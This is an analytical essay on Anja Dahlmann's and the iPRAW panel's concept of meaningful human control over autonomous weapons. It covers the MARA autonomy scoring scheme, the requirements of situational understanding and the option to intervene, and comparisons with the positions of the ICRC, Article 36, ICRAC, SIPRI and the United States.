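# Anja Dahlmann's concept of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

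## Why regulate human control instead of defining autonomy?

Anja Dahlmann is a German political scientist who works on arms control, especially autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats often call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). She and several co-authors have argued that international rules should require meaningful human control over the use of force, meaning that people keep real, informed influence over it rather than just giving formal approval. The degree of control required would vary with the circumstances. On this view, lawmakers can write a rule without first defining autonomy in machines.

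Dahlmann took a master's degree at Göttingen in 2013 and then worked in Berlin at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. There she led the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of researchers funded by the German Foreign Office. The panel formed in March 2017 and included robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former soldiers, according to *The human role in LAWS* (2018), Digital Watch's report on one of its events. Since October 2021 she has headed the Berlin office of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, where she is also writing a doctoral thesis on how international norms about these weapons develop. Most of the relevant texts are either co-authored SWP papers or statements and reports by the whole panel, so readers can seldom tell which part of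 an argument is hers.

### The Geneva talks and the law of targeting

iPRAW wrote mainly for the diplomats who discuss AWS in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering. The talks began in 2014, a year after Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, came out against such weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. In late 2016 the member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Its tasks included the "elaboration of a working definition of LAWS", as UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* records, so the search for a definition was part of the process from the start. In 2019 the states agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

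The discussion centres on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here, and *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, 2021) explains them. Distinction requires the warring parties to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only military targets. If an attack on a legitimate target is likely to harm civilians as well, proportionality requires the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects to outweigh that harm. Precaution requires an attacker, among other things, to break off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

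Armed forces apply these rules within a routine known as the targeting cycle. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems*, give the US military's version for targets that emerge during an operation:

1. Find: search a designated area for targets that meet initial criteria.
2. Fix: identify, locate, classify and prioritise the target.
3. Track: follow it continuously.
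4. Target: decide on the desired effect, work out how to achieve it and get legal approval.
5. Engage: strike with the approved weapon.
6. Assess: review the effects.

Legal approval is part of step four, but legal work also happens outside that step. Dahlmann and Dickow write that some of the weighing can happen before an attack, while some has to wait for the actual situation. They see legal problems for AWS in these fast-moving cycles.

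### An attempt to measure autonomy

Dahlmann's earlier work took a rather different approach. In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015) proposed using a number to determine when a weapon is "too autonomous". Meaningful human control was already a prominent candidate for the dividing line, but they thought nobody yet had a clear idea of what it consisted of. They also considered control alone insufficient, and defined risk as a combination of the degree of human control that remains and the weapon's military potential.

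MARA scores weapons from 1 to 10 on each of fourteen properties, or "vectors" (the paper's summary counts fifteen, but its tables list fourteen). For range, an immobile weapon scores 1 and one that can reach outer space scores 10. For human control, a higher score means less control. A remote cockpit scores 1, and a machine that recognises targets while a person chooses, ranks and attacks them scores 5. At 8, the machine does all of this and a person can veto it. At 9, a person can only abort the whole mission, and at 10 there is no human control.

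The formula adds up the fourteen values and then counts three of them again, because the authors wanted autonomy to weigh more than, say, speed:

MARA = sum of all fourteen values + n × (human control + interaction with the environment + mission tasking)

"Interaction with the environment" is about navigation, and "mission tasking" is about how abstract an order the machine can turn into a choice of target. With n set to 1, the highest possible score is 14 × 10 + 3 × 10 = 170. One of the paper's own comparisons is between the Reaper, a drone that a crew flies remotely, and a stealthy future aircraft extrapolated from UCLASS, a US Navy programme for a carrier-based drone. The future aircraft would be able to find and attack targets on fairly abstract orders.

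| Group of properties | Reaper | UCLASS |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: range, operating time, speed | 17 | 19 |
| Armament: weapon range, kill radius, number of shots | 13 | 14 |
| Human control | 2 | 8 |
| Information processing: sensor coverage, sensor types, navigation, mission tasking | 14 | 27 |
| Exposure to hacking: interface range, directionality, encryption | 19 | 19 |
| Second count of the three autonomy values | 7 | 20 |
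| Total | 72 | 107 |
| Share of 170 | 42% | 63% |

The Reaper's second count is 2 for control, 3 for navigation and 2 for mission tasking, compared with 8, 7 and 5 for UCLASS. Only three of the 35 points between the two aircraft come from the airframe and the weapons.

As a starting point for debate, the authors suggested that regulators look more closely at any system scoring 50% (85 points) or more, a threshold they called "as simple as it is arbitrary". Three of their eleven cases crossed it: UCLASS, an imagined robot insect that poisons its target, and a swarm of such insects. None of the three was in service.

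Dickow and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses. Many values were estimates because the real figures are secret or unpublished. Eleven cases are too few to support firm conclusions. Scoring every property on the same ten-point scale already weights the properties against one another, and choosing the threshold remains a political decision.

The total score is also a poor guide to whether a person made the decisions that IHL requires, though it may indicate how far a weapon could disturb international security. Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself once its crew has switched it to automatic, gets 9 out of 10 for lack of human control but totals only 61. The Eurofighter, which has a pilot on board, gets 1 for lack of control but totals 83, just short of the threshold. An antipersonnel mine, which nobody controls after laying it, comes last with 42. The authors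 included the jet and the mine only as test cases, and they point out that the mine's low score does not make it harmless and that international law bans it for good reasons.

In 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow still held that a weapon's measurable properties (range, speed, operating time and type of armament) deserve attention when the worry is an arms race or the escalation of a conflict, and they cited the MARA paper on that point. But they thought the legal rule should be based on human control.

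### Where technical definitions break down

A broad definition would count any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous, including air defences that armed forces have used for decades. Sari (2026) describes how Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses the kill without operator input, and the German air defence system MANTIS is similar. Under a ban, states might have to give up these weapons, which most CCW members, including Germany, reject. Dahlmann and Dickow discuss a cut-off date that would exempt older systems, but a software update could make an exempt weapon more autonomous without giving anyone more control over it. It is unclear whether the exemption would allow such updates, and compliance would be hard to check.

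Dahlmann and Dickow distinguish LAWS from existing air defence by where the weapon operates. Air defence operates in simple and clearly structured surroundings, while LAWS could operate in complex and changing ones. The distinction is sensible, but it mostly describes where a weapon is used, and weapons can be moved.

Dahlmann and colleagues think that defining a type of weapon, as states did for cluster munitions and incendiary weapons, would not work for autonomous weapons. Autonomous functions can sit on very different platforms and can also be distributed across several. In what engineers call a system of systems, one machine may find the target and another fire at it, which leaves no single object for the definition to describe. Frank Sauer, a co-author of the MARA paper, made the same case in 2021 on a Red Cross blog. He wrote that nobody can tell from the outside how much a given weapon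 depends on human input, and that autonomy may in the end come down to a check box in a user interface.

Defining the technology behind the functions does not help much either. The technology will change, and "artificial intelligence" is itself a vague term, as Dahlmann and colleagues note. Sauer adds that air defences could select and engage targets long before they used machine learning, so a rule about AI would miss weapons that raise the same questions. In the slides for her talk *The Debate on a Regulation of LAWS*, Dahlmann (2024) puts "AI by itself" outside the content of the debate, as "just one enabling technology".

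The last problem is the boundary between "automated" and "autonomous". Dahlmann and Dickow write that robots are neither completely under human control nor fully autonomous, and that software that assists the operator makes the boundary even less clear. They add that nobody has made clear how to define individual degrees of autonomy or what would follow from them. This is somewhat at odds with MARA, which treated autonomy as a matter of degree. According to Digital Watch, Dickow went further at a panel event in April 2018 and denied that a technical continuum exists, arguing that a system lets its user switch between a manual and a fully automated mode. If researchers who have written together for years describe autonomy so differently, a treaty that depends on the description is likely to run into trouble. A ban on LAWS has already failed to find a majority in the Bundestag, partly because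 several parliamentary groups complained that there was no definition.

Dahlmann and colleagues (2021) define AWS broadly but would prohibit only those without sufficient human control, which they call "LAWS" in this paper. Their definition of AWS, borrowed from the Red Cross, covers any weapon that needs no further human intervention to select and engage targets. This includes MANTIS, though in many contexts they consider it to be under sufficient human control even when it fires without intervention. "Sufficient" is still hard to define, but defining it involves asking about people and their decisions, which are also what IHL regulates.

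### Two weapons with the same functions

In a 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW gave the example of two weapon systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One only intercepts incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at the place they came from.

The panel thought that meaningful human control over the interceptor could come from the system's design and from continued supervision after activation. The counterattack also requires someone to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before the weapon uses force there. Because the two systems have the same functions, a definition of autonomy would put them in the same class and could not explain why the counterattack system needs closer control. The panel concluded that attempts to separate automation from autonomy risked "becoming a distraction" and asked states to describe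 minimum requirements for human control instead.

A technical rule could distinguish the two weapons, since one shoots at objects in the air and the other at a place where there are probably people. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would separate many such cases without any theory of control, but not all of them. The same weapon may counterattack the same rocket launcher in an empty field or in the courtyard of an apartment block, and the proportionality judgement would be different.

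### Reasons to require human control at all

No treaty yet explicitly requires human control over weapons. Dahlmann and colleagues derive this duty indirectly from IHL and also justify it on grounds of responsibility, ethics and military interest. Some of these grounds depend on what machines can do, so technological change affects them more than the others.

The claim that machines cannot apply the law is the most open to challenge. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that there was no technical way to turn abstract legal concepts such as distinction into machine rules, and that there might never be one. They allowed for exceptions in simple environments without people, but warned that the surroundings or the enemy's tactics could change. Two years later Dahlmann and colleagues wrote that weighing legal considerations in a dynamic situation requires an understanding of context that machines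 are incapable of. These claims are about the technology of the time. Dahlmann and Dickow also wrote that machines did not understand their environment and would not in the foreseeable future, citing voice assistants that gave odd answers to questions with subtle context. That example is out of date as evidence about AI in general, since current models routinely answer such questions.

According to GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, the autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan still cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians in urban fighting, so the objection still applies to deployed weapons. However, a case for human control that rests only on this objection would fail if targeting software became good enough.

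The military argument for human control also depends on how the machines behave. Commanders want an attack's effects to serve the mission, and they do not want a weapon's unforeseen action to escalate a crisis. Dahlmann and Dickow expected growing autonomy to make weapons faster and, partly because of learning algorithms, harder to predict, leaving little chance to correct a mistake. A weapon that proved dependable would weaken this argument. Speed also gives militaries a reason to give up human control, because if one side's weapons react faster than any human can, the other side has a motive to remove people from the process as well.

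Responsibility is a stronger reason to regulate human control. Some experts fear that nobody could be held responsible for what an AWS does. Others reply that commanders are always responsible for the lawfulness of the attacks they order, whatever weapon they use. Dahlmann and colleagues answer that it makes sense to hold commanders responsible only if they could foresee the weapon's effects. iPRAW's 2018 report *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* includes a related condition that control must be sufficient for the outcome to reflect the operator's intention. Better engineering could make effects easier to foresee, so commanders could fairly be held responsible for more of them, but it would not make the weapon itself responsible.

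This is close to what seems the most durable legal argument in these texts. Even if engineers could translate distinction and proportionality into code, Dahlmann and Dickow write, the human being "would remain the legal subject and must therefore make the decision". The premise that the law binds people and states, not machines, is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that a human must therefore make the decision. A commander might comply with a rule by choosing a tool that applies it reliably, and CCW states have not agreed that existing law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging each target. The argument also needs the claim that part of the weighing cannot happen in advance, because it depends on facts that emerge only during the attack. Dahlmann and Dickow do hold this, but it reopens the question of what machines can judge.

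Their argument from human dignity is also meant to hold regardless of technical progress. A person who decides to kill in war should understand that he or she is taking a life. A machine has no understanding of mortality or of the value of life, so the person it selects becomes a mere object, a data point. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow stated that the use of autonomous weapons would violate the dignity of the victims, soldiers and civilians alike. In the 2021 paper, Dahlmann and colleagues are more careful. They compare this duty-based ethics with a utilitarian one, which considers only effects and would justify violating dignity if doing so saved many lives. They conclude that such weapons are probably not an option for the German armed forces, but only if one follows the duty-based view, which is common in German case law, and also assumes that too much automation in target selection violates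 dignity.

The argument will not persuade someone who rejects either assumption, and no experiment could settle the matter. It also concerns only people as targets, so it applies to the weapon that fires back at a gun crew but not to the one that shoots down the shell. Any case for human control over the interceptor has to rest on the law, responsibility or the wish for predictable effects.

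## What must people understand and be able to do, and when?

For iPRAW, human control over a weapon has two elements. At least one person must understand the situation, and that person must be able to step in. The panel calls these situational understanding and the option to intervene. Engineers have to provide for both when they build the weapon (control by design), and armed forces have to keep both available when they use it (control in use). That makes four requirements:

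| | By design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational understanding | An interface that shows the surroundings, the weapon's mode and the reasons for its results | An operator who follows changes around the target and notices malfunctions or hacking |
| Option to intervene | A means to change or stop the weapon's action, and failure modes that halt the use of force | Procedures and time to review a decision and change it before the weapon engages |

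In its 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW explained that understanding has to continue throughout the operation because circumstances can change. Civilians may enter the area, and a combatant may surrender or be wounded and unable to fight, in which case the law protects him from attack. The operator also has to watch the weapon itself to discover a malfunction or a hack before it has catastrophic effects. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also makes awareness of the weapon and its surroundings the first part of control, and warns that poor training can defeat it.

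The system's design and interface must let the operator see why it has produced a particular result, though he or she does not need to understand the software. A screen that shows only a red symbol marked "hostile" would presumably be inadequate, but it might suffice if it also showed the object's course, its speed and the sensor readings behind the label. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise describes interfaces as the means by which operators stay aware of the situation and, if necessary, override the machine.

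iPRAW's most concrete demand concerns failure modes, which determine what a weapon does when something goes wrong. At every stage of the targeting cycle, they must give the operator enough time and information to grasp the problem, make clear what he or she now has to do, and halt the use of force immediately. The halt is a sensible default for a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town. On a ship under missile attack it could cost the crew their lives, and the statement makes no exception for that case.

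Dahlmann's *Human Control in the Use of Force* (2020) sets out what intervention in use requires. The operator or commander must be able to review the legal assessment during the attack and translate a new decision into the weapon's behaviour before it engages, which takes more than an off switch. The short paper appeared in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume from FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry. Dahlmann drew the text from iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019), so the ideas are the panel's, though she signed this version alone.

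"Control by design" has two meanings in these texts. Digital Watch reported that Dickow, at the panel's 2018 event, used it for technical features that enable human control, such as the interface. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020) uses it for deliberate design choices that restrict what the weapon can do, especially its autonomous functions in selecting and engaging targets. A hurried crew can ignore a good interface but cannot make the weapon exceed its built-in limits, although a software update could change those limits. Neither kind of design guarantees control in use, and the panel concedes that a seller cannot know how closely the buyer will supervise the weapon. Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars, welcomed the distinction between design and use, but added that ultimate responsibility lies in the specific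 context in which people use force.

### The last human decision

In her Rio paper, Dahlmann considers the most relevant moment to be the last decision a human has to make about selecting and engaging a target, which may come well before or after launch. Autonomous functions can move this decision to a very early stage of the operation, which she thinks creates two legal difficulties. The person may have to approve a class of targets instead of a specific one. The surroundings may also change between the decision and the strike, so that the original proportionality assessment no longer holds.

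The BONUS artillery shell, which Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes describe in the same FUNAG volume, illustrates both difficulties on a small scale. The shell releases two submunitions, which together search about 32,000 square metres for objects whose heat and shape match those of a military vehicle. The commander chooses the coordinates and a type of object, and the sensors determine which vehicle is hit. But the search is short and follows soon after firing, so little can change. If a weapon searched a whole district for several days, the commander would know much less in advance about the eventual strike.

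The legal meaning of "attack" also matters. Dahlmann notes that distinction and proportionality are legal requirements in the planning phase, but become to some extent a question of feasibility during the attack. Suppose the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, which then flies for two days. An armed force that had built it without a radio link could argue that reviewing the decision was not feasible. Dahlmann does not describe this loophole, but control by design would help to close it by requiring engineers to make a review feasible. McFarland sets a compatible minimum in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*. He writes that IHL does not explicitly prescribe any type or degree of intervention, but that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations in an operation.

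### How much control is enough?

Dahlmann thinks that a single level of control for all weapons is probably out of reach, because there are too many combinations of surroundings, military needs and weapon capabilities. In the 2021 SWP paper, Dahlmann and colleagues name three factors that determine the appropriate form of control:

1. the parameters of the attack, such as the specifications for the target and the time frame;
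2. the surroundings of the military target;
3. the interaction between human and machine.

UNIDIR found that a grouping very similar to the SWP authors' had wide support by 2022. It consists of control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through human–machine interaction.

The three factors depend on one another. Dahlmann and colleagues give the example of a weapon that operates for days over a large area, where an attack on a legitimate target could affect civilians. Interaction should then be quite close, so that military decision-makers can respond to unforeseen events and adjust their legal assessments. (The paper files the duration under "surroundings" here, although its own list puts the time frame with the target. The categories overlap, which does little harm as long as people assess the combination.)

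The operator of such a weapon needs current information about each place where it might strike, and a connection that lets them call off the strike in time. If the armed force cannot provide these, it can compensate by cutting the mission from days to minutes, shrinking the area, or limiting the weapon to targets that are unlikely to be near civilians. But long missions over large areas are also where militaries have good reason to do without supervision. As Dahlmann and Dickow point out, a remotely controlled system usually has to abort its mission when the communication link fails, which can endanger the force's own soldiers. If an enemy jams the link, commanders therefore have a motive to let the weapon continue alone, even though they can no longer monitor it.

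The 2021 paper also compares a system that intercepts missiles on the open sea with one that keeps combatants from crossing a border on land. It argues that the system at sea probably doesn't need to be monitored as closely, because its targets are munitions, civilians are usually few, and each engagement is brief. Most of the control can come from the design and from the crew's decision to switch the system on, provided the crew knows which mode the system is in and can switch it off when a friendly aircraft approaches.

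The border system targets people, and a refugee or farmer may enter the same strip of land as a soldier, or the soldier may surrender. Whoever supervises the system needs to see this as it happens and be able to stop the system from firing. Dahlmann and colleagues do not say whether a person would have to approve every shot. At the 2018 event, Dickow presented a spectrum of control. At its strictest end, humans frequently update their understanding of the situation and must act to initiate each attack. The border system seems to belong near that end, since a soldier can surrender, and so stop being a lawful target, within seconds.

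The factors indicate which conditions call for tighter control, but not how much control is sufficient. The paper sets no maximum area, duration or response time, and states that only an approximate formula is possible. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, also reject a uniform rule and accept that milder control may suffice for some defensive systems.

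### Boxed autonomy

Limits on time and space can partly replace supervision. At the 2018 event, Dahlmann described the scenario that requires the least human control, which the panel calls "boxed autonomy". People gather the information and set up all the safeguards in advance. The weapon then operates within fixed limits while no one has an immediate understanding of the situation. If it detects a problem by itself, it follows predefined failure modes.

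iPRAW warned the GGE a year later against expecting too much of such limits. Predictability, it said, is a technical feature of the system. A box may help the commander to mitigate the harmful effects of what the weapon does inside it, but does not make the weapon itself any more predictable. The BONUS shell shows the difference. Minor and Moyes point out that its target profile, the pattern of heat and shape for which it searches, can also match objects other than military vehicles, and so trigger a strike on the wrong thing. A smaller search area makes it less likely that such an object is present. If one is present, the sensor is just as likely to confuse it with a target as before.

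iPRAW is right about the machine, though the law is mainly concerned with the effects of an attack. If a commander knows that an area will contain only enemy warships for the next ten minutes, he or she can foresee the possible effects fairly well without knowing which ship the weapon will choose. This reasoning depends on the box staying as it was. Over several days, fishing boats may enter, and then somebody has to notice. The Red Cross's position fits this point, since ICRC (2026) combines limits on duration, area and scale with supervision and timely intervention.

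It is also doubtful whether boxed autonomy meets iPRAW's own minimum requirements. Dickow said in 2018 that the option to intervene and regain control should be available at all times, yet the lowest point on his spectrum had no immediate option to intervene. iPRAW's 2020 paper requires both elements "during operation". Read literally, this excludes a weapon that nobody can observe or recall after launch, however small its box. If studying the area and deciding to launch counted as exercising both elements, the option to intervene would mean only the option not to launch, which anyone who fires an ordinary weapon also has.

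### MANTIS and the definition of an autonomous weapon

MANTIS, the German air-defence system, raises a similar question about wording. It meets the functional definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) that Dahlmann and colleagues borrow from the Red Cross, but they still consider it sufficiently controlled in many contexts. They also infer from this definition that an AWS is a weapon without human control over its critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Taken literally, this means that MANTIS has no human control over these functions but is still sufficiently controlled in many contexts.

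Most of this tension disappears if the functional definition is used only to identify weapons that need examination, and the three factors then determine whether human control is sufficient. The usual wording of such definitions suits this purpose. Sari quotes a US Defense Department directive on weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Can" refers to a capability, and "further" implies that someone has already intervened, at least by activating the weapon. In close-range air defence, according to the SWP paper, a person has specified the target clearly enough in advance, and the weapon works only in a very limited context. People therefore do control the weapon, though they exercise much of that control before it fires.

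This reading works only if the authors give up their inference or take "control" in that sentence to mean direct intervention at the moment of selection. If every AWS lacked human control by definition, there would be nothing to examine. Their verdict on MANTIS is also limited to "many" contexts, and the same system might well fail beside a busy civilian airport.

The screening test also misses weapons whose operator must press a button before each shot. Such a weapon is not an AWS under the functional definition, so nobody would examine it, even if software had found the target, ranked it and labelled it as hostile, leaving the operator five seconds to agree.

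### When software filters what the operator sees

Dahlmann and Dickow are especially worried about assistance systems, which filter sensor data, offer the operator options, and sometimes take over decisions entirely. They doubt that people can really understand the information or how the algorithms arrived at the options. They note that in civilian life, some users are no longer fully aware of how much assistants influence their decisions.

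Dahlmann and her co-authors describe how responsibility moves step by step from people to machines. Unmanned systems bring more sensors, which produce more data than people can absorb, so armed forces introduce filters. As the data grows, the filters gain decision-making authority and the operators become supervisors. The speed of combat adds to the pressure. If one person supervises twenty drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, that person has an average of thirty seconds per proposal and no time for anything else. The 2021 paper calls the result a creeping loss of human control and traces it to combinations of assistance systems and automated steps that are unproblematic on their own.

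iPRAW was more optimistic in 2019. It told the GGE that new techniques often allow better human control, because operators receive more frequent updates and can intervene sooner. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote in the same year that it was questionable whether more sensor data led to better human decisions, since a flood of information can unsettle decision-makers and delay them. Which of these happens probably depends on the filter. If it shapes what reaches the operator and no human can control it, Dahlmann and Dickow doubt that a significant level of control remains, or that anyone can attribute the resulting decisions to a person.

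People may also defer to the machine when they have the information to contradict it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) divide human supervision into levels and warn that a veto with a time limit distorts judgement. They cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three pilots. Patriot is an air-defence weapon, a class that the SWP authors often consider easy to control. Its failures show that air defence is a simple case only as long as no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, but a single system's failures cannot show how often supervisors miss such errors, or whether they would have done better without the software.

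Some of iPRAW's requirements address these problems. Designers would have to show the operator the reasons for a proposal, and procedures would have to allow time to consider it. Training can help too, but Dahlmann and Dickow expect the demands on personnel to rise. Armed forces would then need highly qualified operators, who may be hard to find, or have to move the more demanding decisions to a higher level of command.

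The operator's understanding may depend on the same software whose mistakes he or she is supposed to catch. Dahlmann and Dickow warn that algorithms produce unpredictable results when their training data are distorted, and that representative military data are scarce. If a badly trained program mistakes a tractor for a tank, the explanation it generates may be no more reliable than the label. The operator would need independent evidence, such as the unprocessed video, and enough time to look at it. This requirement could be read into "situational understanding", but it is not explicit in the panel's statement.

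A rule cannot simply forbid filtering either. The campaign group Article 36, which popularised the term "meaningful human control", holds that a person who merely approves an attack on the basis of automatically filtered information is not really part of the decision. Critics reply that much of the information military decision-makers receive today has already been filtered. Dahlmann and colleagues accept this but do not see it as an objection to meaningful human control. That seems right, though it leaves them without a way to distinguish a filter that helps an operator understand the situation from one that replaces the operator's own understanding.

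One problem is that both elements describe what a person is able to do, so an operator who approves every proposal without looking still has the option to intervene. An armed force could test whether operators use this option by running exercises in which testers mix false targets with real ones and count how many false targets the operators reject. Repeating the exercise whenever it added an assistance function could also help it detect a gradual loss of control that it would miss by inspecting each function separately.

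## How does the concept differ from those of the Red Cross, campaigners and the United States?

Article 36 began its series of papers on "meaningful human control" in 2013, although Amoroso and Tamburrini found the phrase in writing on robotic warfare from more than ten years earlier. Roff and Moyes set out two premises behind the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for CCW delegates. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and the second is that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control.

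Dahlmann and her co-authors start from much the same position as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They disagree about what people must control, how late people must be able to change it, and whether some weapons are unacceptable however closely people supervise them.

### Control over each attack

Article 36 asks for control over individual attacks, and Roff and Moyes give a legal reason. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a person must judge every attack at the tactical level. A general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move on to a second attack unless a person ordered it to.

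Roff and Moyes worry that, without their rule, autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If a drone hunts radar sites across a province for a week and all of this counts as one attack, the commander makes a single legal judgement at the start. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how long or how wide an attack may be, so the scope of their rule is uncertain too. Dahlmann's demand that someone be able to review the legal assessment during the attack helps somewhat, because it applies even if lawyers define the attack broadly.

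Roff and Moyes list four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context;
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

iPRAW's situational understanding and option to intervene roughly match the second and third. But where a system works faster than people can, Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by another system or process, while iPRAW wants a person to be able to step in. On this point the German-funded panel is stricter than the campaigners.

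ICRAC, the scholars' committee, was stricter still. In the statement that Asaro delivered, ICRAC (2019) proposed that a commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area in "each and every attack", take an active part with enough time to deliberate about the target, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. It wanted principles that hold for all weapons regardless of context. A crew under missile fire has no time to deliberate about each missile, so the second condition, taken literally, would rule out the automatic mode of Phalanx. (Asaro offered the conditions only as a starting point for discussion.)

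Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing in the same committee's series of papers, avoid that result by varying the control with the weapon and its use. They adapt a scale of five levels:

| Level | Who does what | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always (default) |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Always (default) |
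| 3 | A program selects and a person must approve | Targets mapped in advance, or structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | A program selects and engages, and a person can override it | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles, as with Phalanx or MANTIS |
| 5 | A program acts on goals set at activation, with no further human involvement | Never |

Levels 3 and 4 would be allowed only as exceptions that states had agreed internationally and written down as "if-then" rules. Swarming, loitering and learned behaviour would count against an exception. Dahlmann's three context factors set no default level of control. A state that wants looser control can weigh these factors for itself, whereas under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme it would first have to persuade other states. Amoroso and Tamburrini's ban on level 5 would also rule out boxed autonomy, and probably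 the BONUS shell, which nobody supervises after firing.

### Predictability and the Red Cross

According to Dahlmann and colleagues, the ICRC named two necessary elements of control in 2019. The last human decision must be fairly close in time and space to the weapon's effect, and the user must be able to predict what the weapon will do. iPRAW derived its own minimum requirements from these elements. The requirements are connected to the elements because the more time passes between decision and strike, the more someone has to keep watching.

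The ICRC told the GGE the same year, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), that limits on time and space can make the consequences of using a system more predictable. This seems to contradict iPRAW's warning that such limits do not make a system more predictable, but most of the conflict arises because iPRAW was talking about the machine and the ICRC mainly about the outcome. The ICRC itself distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which means knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which means knowing the outcome. A pressure mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, since it explodes under a certain weight, but whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when.

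In May 2021 the ICRC went beyond describing control and asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against persons. For all other autonomous weapons, it asked for limits on the types of target; the duration, area and scale of use; the situations of use; and how people supervise and deactivate them.

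The ICRC still holds this position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated version of a 2025 paper of the same title. The wording is, if anything, firmer, because the 2026 summary limits use to places without civilians, which the ICRC gave in 2021 only as an example of a limit on situations of use. The ICRC also says existing law requires commanders to assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

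The two positions therefore differ on the weapon that operates for days over a large area with civilians in it. Dahlmann and colleagues ask for close human involvement, while the ICRC's limits would rule out using an autonomous weapon there.

The ICRC's paper is also narrower in that it leaves out software that only supports human decisions, which the ICRC covers in a separate submission on military AI. Dahlmann and Dickow want regulation to consider such assistance systems too.

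### The SIPRI report and Dahlmann's three factors

Dahlmann's factors closely resemble a scheme in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues wrote it after a June 2019 workshop that Dahlmann attended. The participants worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and the exercise suggested that no single combination of controls suits every case. The report sorts the controls into the same three types that UNIDIR found widely accepted two years later.

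Boulanin and colleagues use nearly the same headings as the 2021 SWP paper, but they use them differently. Dahlmann and colleagues treat the surroundings mainly as a circumstance that determines how closely people must supervise. Boulanin and colleagues also treat them as something an armed force can change, for instance by declaring an exclusion zone for ships or by putting up fences and warning signs. This gives a commander more options, though they add that people must still judge distinction and proportionality when there is a fence.

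They also pay more attention to the people doing the supervising. They cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run robotic vehicles safely:

humans = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Twenty drones with one payload each would need 20 + 20 + 1 = 41 people. Few armies would buy drone swarms that needed so many, since one attraction of swarms is that they save personnel. The formula is a rule of thumb, not a legal minimum, but it suggests that one operator watching twenty drones might fall far short of "situational understanding".

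Boulanin and colleagues also discuss weapons that fall outside the functional definition because an operator approves each shot. They write that if the approval is only a rubber stamp, the weapon could be an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled system. The test is then whether the operator deliberates about the target, which is much closer to Dahlmann's concern than whether the operator has to press a button.

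### Judgment instead of control

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from a 2012 Defense Department directive and remains in the 2023 revision. According to Dahlmann and colleagues, the US rejects "human control" because it takes this to mean direct manual intervention, which could hinder an operation. In this view, the priority is for the commander's intention to take effect in battle, and automation may help with that. For example, a missile that corrects its own course towards the ship the commander chose may serve that intention better than one steered by hand.

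This objection is weak against Dahlmann's concept, which does not require manual steering. iPRAW also wanted the outcome to reflect the operator's intention. The two positions differ over what happens after launch. A commander who studies an area carefully and then fires a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgement, and may well have satisfied the American wording. iPRAW would object that nobody can respond if the situation changes.

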